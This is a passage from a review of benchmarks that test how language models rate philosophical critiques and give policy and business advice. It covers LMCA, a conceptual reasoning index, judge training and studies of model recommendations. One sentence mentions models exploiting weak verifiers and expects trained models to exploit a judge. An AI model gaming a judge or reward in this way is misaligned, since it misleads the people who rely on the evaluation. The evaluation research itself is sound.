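Random ratings should get about half the pairs wrong, so their error of 0.173 implies that the human ratings in a typical pair differed by about 0.35. GPT-5's error is about 23% of that difference, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are about ±0.02, too wide to rank the top three models reliably. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. This is reassuring if you think general ability should help, but it also means the ranking adds little to what other benchmarks had already shown.

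Extended reasoning made little difference. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 0.111. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told every model to think step by step before giving a rating. The models without extended reasoning therefore also worked through the critique in their visible answers, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional reasoning.

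*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later included a small evaluation of models with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the errors were 0.108 and 0.100. Reasoning apparently helps, but most of the models' ability to judge doesn't depend on it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

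In August 2026, the dataset became the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a combined score from three tests. By then it contained 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings in total. At most 679 critiques could have had more than one rating, so more than half still had only one. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory with objectively correct answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, the questions concern problems in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its own copies, will do. Guessing would get 40% right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so this part of the index can no longer do much to distinguish the best models. The index leaves out another 130 questions that only reveal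 a model's attitudes.

The remaining 20% comes from ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which checks whether a model's answers in separate conversations can all be right. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them alone, so it would fail if it gave a 20% chance that some AI systems are conscious and a 25% chance that some are conscious and deserve legal protection. Models generated nearly 14,000 such checks of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues approved by hand. In each check, the model gives either probabilities or an order of preference.

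Preferences are more relevant to how an advisor weighs considerations. Suppose an advisor prefers policy A to B in one conversation, B to C in another, and C to A in a third. No fixed set of weights could produce all three answers, so either the advisor's weights are changing or something else is affecting its choices. But a model could pass the check on combined claims without evaluating any of them, by giving every claim a 50% chance.

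Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling is 91, which combines the ceiling of 85 on LMCA mentioned earlier with 100 on the other two tests: 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Since the other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56 on LMCA.

Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but worse on the index, which is some evidence that the index measures something besides general ability. When Fable 5 refused a question, the researchers used Opus 5's answer. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. Developers have released newer models since the August results, so the best score today is probably higher.

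LMCA scores from 2026 can't be compared with the ranking errors from 2025. According to Epoch AI, the new score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average human ratings, multiplied by 100. For the three critiques in the earlier example, the correlation is 0.76, which gives a score of 76, while the error on the old measure is 0.13. The new score also uses positions with only one critique, which the old one had to leave out. This makes better use of the data, but clues in the writing could now help a model on those positions too.

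The choice of measure matters beyond the index because other researchers have begun to use LMCA to check for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, for example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and included LMCA among their tests of those models.

### Training a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques as the experts do. The model gives a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The researchers then average the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If it gives a 50% chance to 2, 30% to 3 and 20% to 7, for example, the rating is 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.3.

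The researchers trained the model to concentrate its probability around the expert's rating, with nearby digits counting as nearly right. If training had rewarded only the right average, the model could have reached a rating of 4.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data and tested each trained model on critiques it hadn't seen.

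The trained model did better than the original in all five and closed about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8. In one of the five, the researchers later trained the model for four times as long, on fewer critiques. Its error had been 0.111 before training and 0.076 after the standard amount, and the longer training reduced it to 0.053. That is a large gain from only 262 critiques, but it comes from a single test.

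Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. The table shows how the models rated unseen critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or less.

| Author of the critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or more | Trained model rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model gave high ratings to nearly worthless critiques, especially machine-written ones, perhaps because it mistook fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. The way Cooper and colleagues built the dataset could also explain some of the difference. They had other models rate large numbers of machine-written critiques and deliberately included some that the best of those models had wrongly rated highly. Qwen wasn't one of the models used to select these critiques, but similar models may make similar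 mistakes.

The researchers tested the model on reworded critiques to see whether training had taught it to recognize bad arguments or only to distrust machine-written prose, and the improvement remained. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. With longer training, the Mandarin error in the division they retested fell to 0.055, almost as low as in English. These results make it unlikely that the model had merely memorized phrases, but it may still rely on clues that survive rewording, such as a critique's length or number of points.

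Even a genuine improvement of this kind is only a first step toward weighing objections. An advisor that stops taking worthless objections seriously is more useful, but it still has to decide which of the good ones should count most. The researchers could test this ability by calculating the error only on pairs in which the expert gave both critiques at least 0.4.

They hope that such judges could eventually help train models to argue better, and they expect those models to find ways to exploit the judge, as models did with the weak verifiers in the rubric experiments. Cooper and colleagues already use a related method to assess arguments that models write. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing expert ratings of existing critiques of that position. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include them yet.

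### Earlier collections of rated arguments

Researchers had built datasets of rated arguments long before LMCA. In 2016, Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published one that rated arguments from the web by how convincing people found them. Around 2020, IBM released several more as part of Project Debater, its attempt to build a machine that could debate people. Each item paired a claim with an argument for or against it, and crowd workers either gave the argument a single score or chose the better of two.

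These arguments were only a sentence or two long, which suited the language technology of the time but left little to evaluate. We also can't tell from a single score whether people disliked an argument because it was wrong or because it was beside the point. And when crowd workers say an argument is convincing, they are reporting its effect on them, which is poor evidence that it ought to convince anyone.

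More recent datasets, such as DebateBench (2025), use transcripts of competitive debates with the judges' scores. The speeches are much longer, and the judges are experienced at comparing arguments. But the scores are for whole speeches, so they don't show what the judges thought of a particular objection. LMCA includes 18 positions adapted from DebateBench and has its own ratings of individual critiques.

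### From one objection to a decision

LMCA's raters take positions fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system tends to elect extremists gets a centrality of 0, because the position is not that the system is better overall. This keeps the ratings consistent, but a good advisor would still mention the extremists. Similarly, if a memo's only claim is that free buses would help residents reach jobs, the lost fares have a centrality of 0 as an objection to the memo, even though they are the most important consideration in the decision.

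Refuting an argument for a plan also differs from refuting the plan. When a position is an argument, the rubric measures how much of that argument's force the critique removes. Even a perfect objection to the claim about cleaner air would not affect the claim about jobs. To reach a recommendation, the advisor would still have to weigh what remains of the arguments for the plan against the arguments on the other side.

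The combined effect of several objections depends on how much they overlap, so their strengths can't just be added. Suppose each of two objections would refute 40% of a position on its own. If they are independent, someone who was fully confident in the position should end up at 36% confidence (0.6 × 0.6). If they make the same point in different words, the figure should be 60%. An advisor who subtracted 40 points for each would arrive at 20%, which is wrong in both cases.

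A tester could build an exercise on this from the existing rubric, which already has instructions for handling a critique that attacks several claims. The model would estimate how much of a position survives each of two objections alone, then both together. Experts would rate the same objections separately and together. If half of the pairs made the same point twice in different words, a model that only counted objections would do badly.

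## Tests of AI advice on foreign policy, public policy and business strategy

Advisors have to make recommendations as well as rate objections. Researchers have tested language models on decisions like those governments and companies face, but the tests measure quite different things. An item from a foreign-policy benchmark illustrates the differences. Country A has declared its border treaty with country B void. The disputed land holds important natural resources, and A's analysts think A's forces could at least match B's there. A can either accept the old border or send troops to occupy the area and then bargain.

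Recording which option a model picks measures its *preference*, asking what A's analysts believe tests its *comprehension*, and reversing the order of the options tests its *consistency*. None of these shows whether the model is good at *weighing*, or giving the resources and the risk of war the importance they deserve. A model could understand every sentence and recommend restraint every time, yet give the same advice about a worthless strip of desert as about a country's only water supply.

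### How often models recommend force

The item comes from a benchmark by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes its 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three options. The researchers put different countries into the roles of A and B to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models.

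In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force in about 17% of the two-option escalation questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 45%. These figures don't show which model gives better advice. Jensen and colleagues say the benchmark has no right answers, and their reviewers checked that the options in each scenario were about equally reasonable. This design is sensible for measuring preferences, but it excludes cases in which a choice would reveal bad judgment. The researchers suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and officials, which would show whether a model is more hawkish than the professionals but not whether it should be.

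The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The researchers call this a bias, and it may be one, but a country's name also carries information about its allies, forces and past behavior. A tester could check by stating those facts in the scenario and then changing only the name. The test is also less varied than its number of questions implies, because each scenario appears about 166 times on average, along with any quirk in its wording.

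A model's preferences can't be guessed from where its developer is based. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at 2,104 United Nations resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported. GPT-5 supported 96% of these resolutions, Gemini 83%, Claude Sonnet 65% and the Chinese model DeepSeek only 36%. On at least one resolution, the models' support for fighting poverty apparently outweighed any reservations about the rest of the text. That could be a preference, or the models may have given too little weight to what the resolution would commit governments to.

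### Models and students in the same crisis

Comparing models with people seems to come closer to a test of judgment. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four simulations from graduate courses, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organization. In each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. All but the wildfire exercise had a second round. Six models received the same background material and menus.

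In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, they did so 16% to 33% of the time. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so in the second round the models matched them about as often as chance would.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their published prompt has the models answer for both rounds at once, while the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. If the models were never given those results, they were responding to a different situation from the students. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, perhaps because they predicted that a crisis exercise would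 get worse.

The students are also a weak standard because there was only one group in each role, so we can't tell how often two groups would have made the same choice. If two groups would have agreed about 55% of the time, Gemini's 54% agreement with the students in the first round would be as high as anyone could expect. The researchers say that agreement measures similarity, not the quality of a strategy.

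### Taking a position and keeping it

Consistency tests do not need a standard to judge answers against. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about issues that divide people who otherwise share an ideology. A reasonable person could take either side of each issue, and both positions are normal policy somewhere. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs its own. Models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, so they could express indifference but could not support both positions in one answer.

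The models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent, but when they took a stance on an issue, they agreed with each other remarkably closely. Incoherence counts against an advisor whatever the right policy is, because a client who asks twice may get opposite advice. The agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on much of the same text could share mistakes as easily as correct judgments.

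An advisor can also be too consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had eight models vote on 48 Swiss referendums with three different amounts of information. The models gave the same vote 81% to 96% of the time, and adding arguments did not systematically change their votes. They may have known the arguments already, but a model that weighs considerations well should change its vote when given a new and decisive argument against its position.

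The same experiment shows why agreement with outcomes should be compared with a baseline. Grok matched the Swiss electorate in 29 of the 48 referendums (60%), although it voted yes only three times. At least 26 of its matches were therefore on proposals that voters rejected, and a program that always voted no would have matched those too. GPT-5.4 matched the electorate 47 times, but the results are public, so it may have memorized some of them.

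### Dividing a social budget

An advisor dividing a fixed budget has to set priorities, because money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) told four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas. The prompt gave the total and described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain. Each model did this six times per country, producing 48 budgets.

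The researchers compared the results with approximate European spending, using figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The models gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing more than four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models mirror public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions.

How the researchers divided the areas may explain as much. Housing had seven of the 72 items and pensions had five, so a model that split its spending equally among the items would spend 9.7% on housing and 6.9% on pensions. The third column below shows this calculation. The models' figures for pensions and housing are for Spain, and those for Germany are similar.

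| Area | Real spending | Even split over items | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 42.5% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Health | 27.5% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
| Family | 9% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 9.7% | 11.2% |
| Housing | 2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to an even split than to real spending. GPT-4o gave pensions in Spain 7.9%, almost exactly what an even split would give them. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%, so it clearly did more than divide the money evenly. A tester could combine the seven housing items into two and check whether the models then spend less on housing. If they did, the original figures would reflect how the form lists items more than the models' priorities.

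The comparison with real spending is also somewhat unfair because the OECD shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94%, while the models had to fund education, justice and the environment as well. If we count only the five areas in the table, pensions get about 26% of the models' money and 49% of real spending. The gap is still large, but closer to a factor of two than three.

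Actual spending isn't necessarily ideal either. Moving Spain from 42.5% to 15.3% would take about $106 billion a year out of a $390 billion budget, much of it already promised to pensioners. Proposing this as something a government could do next year would show a misunderstanding of the problem, but proposing it for a welfare state designed from scratch might just reflect different priorities. The prompt allows both readings, and a tester could remove the ambiguity by supplying the current budget and asking for changes.

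Repeating the task showed how stable the priorities were. Claude's six pension figures for Spain stayed between about 24% and 26%, while DeepSeek's health figures ranged from 7% to 24%. Stability across countries is less desirable, because the prompt described different problems for Spain and Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries, while Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

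### Knowing the order but not the amounts

Political scientists have reference data for one kind of priority, the share of its manifesto that a party gives to each topic. Trained coders for the Manifesto Project produce these data by sorting each statement in a manifesto by topic. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) used these shares to test seven models on eight Japanese and South Korean parties, without showing the models the manifestos.

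| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party that stresses an issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Place one party on a four-level scale | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the baseline, which is the score from giving the same answer every time. The models did far better than the baseline when they compared parties and worse when they placed one party on the scale. Of the two scores of about 58%, one is more than twice its baseline and the other is well below its baseline.

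Most of the errors overstated an issue's priority. The models called an issue a moderate or major priority 72% of the time, although the manifestos justified this only 34% of the time. Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn from text that often compares parties but rarely gives the share of a manifesto that concerns welfare. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts.

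The low scores also hide a difference in honesty. Claude Sonnet said it didn't know in 54% of cases, and the scoring counted these as failures. When it did answer, it was right about 45% of the time, which beats the fixed answer. (It may have answered only the easier questions.)

This test measures knowledge about parties rather than judgment about policy. A party can also write at length about something it would readily trade away. But the result matters for testing how advisors weigh considerations, because an advisor needs to judge how much each one matters as well as rank them, as the free-bus example showed. If models exaggerate importance in the same way when they give advice, ranking questions would not reveal the error.

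### Understanding policy documents

Some policy benchmarks mainly measure comprehension. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a RAND study by Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), asked AI systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. Their accuracy was 48% to 54%. *PolicyLLM*, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested 11 models on questions from a set of about 21,000 on American and Chinese policy. On Chinese policy, the models' accuracy was 42% to 62% when they had to recall facts such as dates, and 69% to 80% when they had to apply a policy, for example by calculating a payment.

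An advisor who misreads a report will probably weigh its findings badly, so comprehension is worth testing. But a model could calculate all of a program's payments correctly and still be unable to judge whether the program is worth its cost.

AI outputs can also score well despite poor reasoning. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) describe two cases from their own work, one on sorting text into themes and one on summarizing policy. In both, outputs that seemed plausible or scored well could still depart from the reasoning and reading of context that the task needed. For example, a summary of a public consultation might cover all ten topics and score well, but treat a legal objection that could stop the plan as one complaint among many. Yang and Zhu also found that human evaluators can disagree. They recommend judging the process and the evaluator's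 role as well as the output. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

A poorly chosen reference standard can penalize good judgment. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official explanatory memoranda. A bill's sponsors have little reason to emphasize its worst flaw, so a model that identified the flaw could lose marks for departing from the memorandum.

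### What the public tells regulators

American agencies have to invite public comments on proposed rules, which gives testers a record of the objections of people who care about a rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and used them to test models' feedback on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had made. The models' criticisms were broad and lacked the citations, details and personal experience found in people's comments.

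Some of the unmatched feedback may have been good points that nobody raised, so the figure doesn't measure error. Most of the models agreed most with the government's claims (up to 68% of them) and least with those of labor unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to adopt a persona didn't remove the skew. An agency that used such a model to anticipate objections might miss some of the unions' objections.

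The dataset could also support a better test of whether a model can weigh considerations. Spangher and colleagues traced which comments changed the final rules. Among comments linked to a provision that the agency modified, the agency adopted the wording of about 11% and addressed the substance of another 12% in its own words. A tester could give a model a proposed provision with 20 comments and ask it to rank them by how likely they are to change the rule. Unlike an ordinary coverage score, this would penalize a model that treated every comment as equally important. However, the test would still measure what influences an agency's decisions, which may depend more on politics or the threat of a lawsuit than on the merits of the comments.

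### Choosing between business plans

Most tests of business advice have compared models with experts. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) used two sets of 60 business plans, one written by AI and the other submitted to a competition. Models from five companies compared pairs of plans from the same industry and predicted which was more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the instructions and the model's role, such as founder or investor, and presented each pair in both orders.

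Single models were unreliable. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, models picked the same plan in both orders for 29.9% to 80.9% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a model at 29.9% must have been reacting strongly to the order of the plans.

Combining AI evaluations greatly improved agreement with the experts. The combined rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the experts' rankings in the first study and 0.72 in the second. The top plan in the combined rankings was the experts' favorite in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. With about six plans per industry, random guessing would match the experts' favorite in one or two of the ten. Using different models and roles helped modestly, and adding more evaluations helped more.

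Even an erratic judge can be useful. Suppose a model chooses plan A 90% of the time when A comes first, but only 30% of the time when A comes second. If the two choices are independent, the model picks the same plan in both orders only 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. But across both orders, it picks A in (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% of comparisons, so A will come out ahead with enough of them. Averaging over both orders cancels the model's preference for whichever plan comes first, but it would not cancel a preference unrelated to order.

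The experts' opinions are also only a stand-in for success. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects to such comparisons because people and models that agree may share the same biases. It checks predictions against the results of real ventures instead. Experts may not even agree with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI answers from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158. Nearly all the ratings were high, so there were few differences between answers for the experts to agree on. *Aggregate vs Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) used about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas and found that experts disagreed substantially about exact scores but agreed more about which ideas to select.

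Simulations let researchers see how a strategy performs without waiting for market results. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run an imaginary battery company in an exercise widely used in business schools. The models had to balance current profits against investment in new technology. This comes close to testing how well they weigh considerations, because spending too much on either goal hurts the company. But the models' training data may have included advice on how to win, since teachers and students have written about such exercises for years.

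Good strategy also requires discarding some considerations. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared how well people and GPT-4, now a very old model, find past cases that resemble a business problem. GPT-4 found more of the useful analogies but included many poor ones, while people found fewer but chose more accurately.

The Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division summarizes an experiment by Tim Kanis and colleagues in which managers under time pressure considered more factors when they had AI. They also felt more overloaded, and their strategic foresight did not improve. Similarly, Slovic's horse handicappers did not predict races more accurately when they had 40 facts.

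### Telling different values from poor judgment

None of these tests scores a model's ranking of the considerations behind its advice. Even if one did, experts might reject the ranking because they want different things. In another scenario from the CSIS benchmark, for example, a country can join a trade deal that would make cars cheaper, but its labor organizations fear that jobs will move abroad.

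Suppose a model and a panel of experts both predict that the deal will save consumers $2 billion a year and cost 10,000 jobs (the numbers are invented). The model recommends joining and the panel recommends rejecting. If the model values each job at $100,000 a year in consumer savings, the lost jobs count for $1 billion a year, and joining is right. Rejecting is right if the experts value each job at $300,000, because the losses then come to $3 billion. A benchmark that used the panel's recommendation as its answer key would mark the model wrong, even though the two differ only in their values and neither made an error in reasoning.

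A tester can avoid this by stating the government's priorities in the prompt, much as models in the triage experiment were told how bad a missed emergency was. The tester can also vary the number of jobs to check whether the model responds to the facts as well as the priorities.

| Value the government puts on keeping one job | 10,000 jobs lost | 4,000 jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a year | Join (+$1.0 billion) | Join (+$1.6 billion) |
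| $300,000 a year | Reject (−$1.0 billion) | Join (+$0.8 billion) |

A model that recommends joining in all four versions ignores the government's priorities or fails to combine them with the facts. A model that rejects the deal whenever the government values jobs highly takes into account the priority but not the size of the loss. A model that uses both rejects the deal only in the lower left cell.

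Because the prompt gives all the numbers, this test requires only arithmetic. A harder version would replace the job-loss figures with reports from which the model has to estimate them, and ask for the estimate separately from the advice. If the model then recommends joining in the lower left version because it expects only 4,000 losses, it has misjudged the evidence but applied the government's values correctly. If it estimates 10,000 losses and still recommends joining, it has weighed the considerations incorrectly.

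Governments rarely state how much a job is worth, so the tester might have to write that the minister has promised to put jobs ahead of keeping prices down. Experts can interpret that promise differently. To measure how much they do, the tester can have the panel answer once without stated priorities and once with them. If the experts split 6 to 4 the first time and 9 to 1 the second, most of their disagreement was about values, and the second set of answers is a much better answer key. If they still split 6 to 4, they disagree about the facts or about what the promise requires, and the item isn't ready to use.

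Advice to voters already works somewhat like this, because the voter supplies the values. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) judged a model's recommendations by how well the party matched the voter's own policy positions. The improvement in match over the party people had actually voted for was 43% larger for those with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. A socialist and a conservative could both get a perfect recommendation by this standard. But it assumes that policy is all a voter should care about, so someone who rejected the best-matching party because its leader was corrupt would be counted as having chosen poorly.
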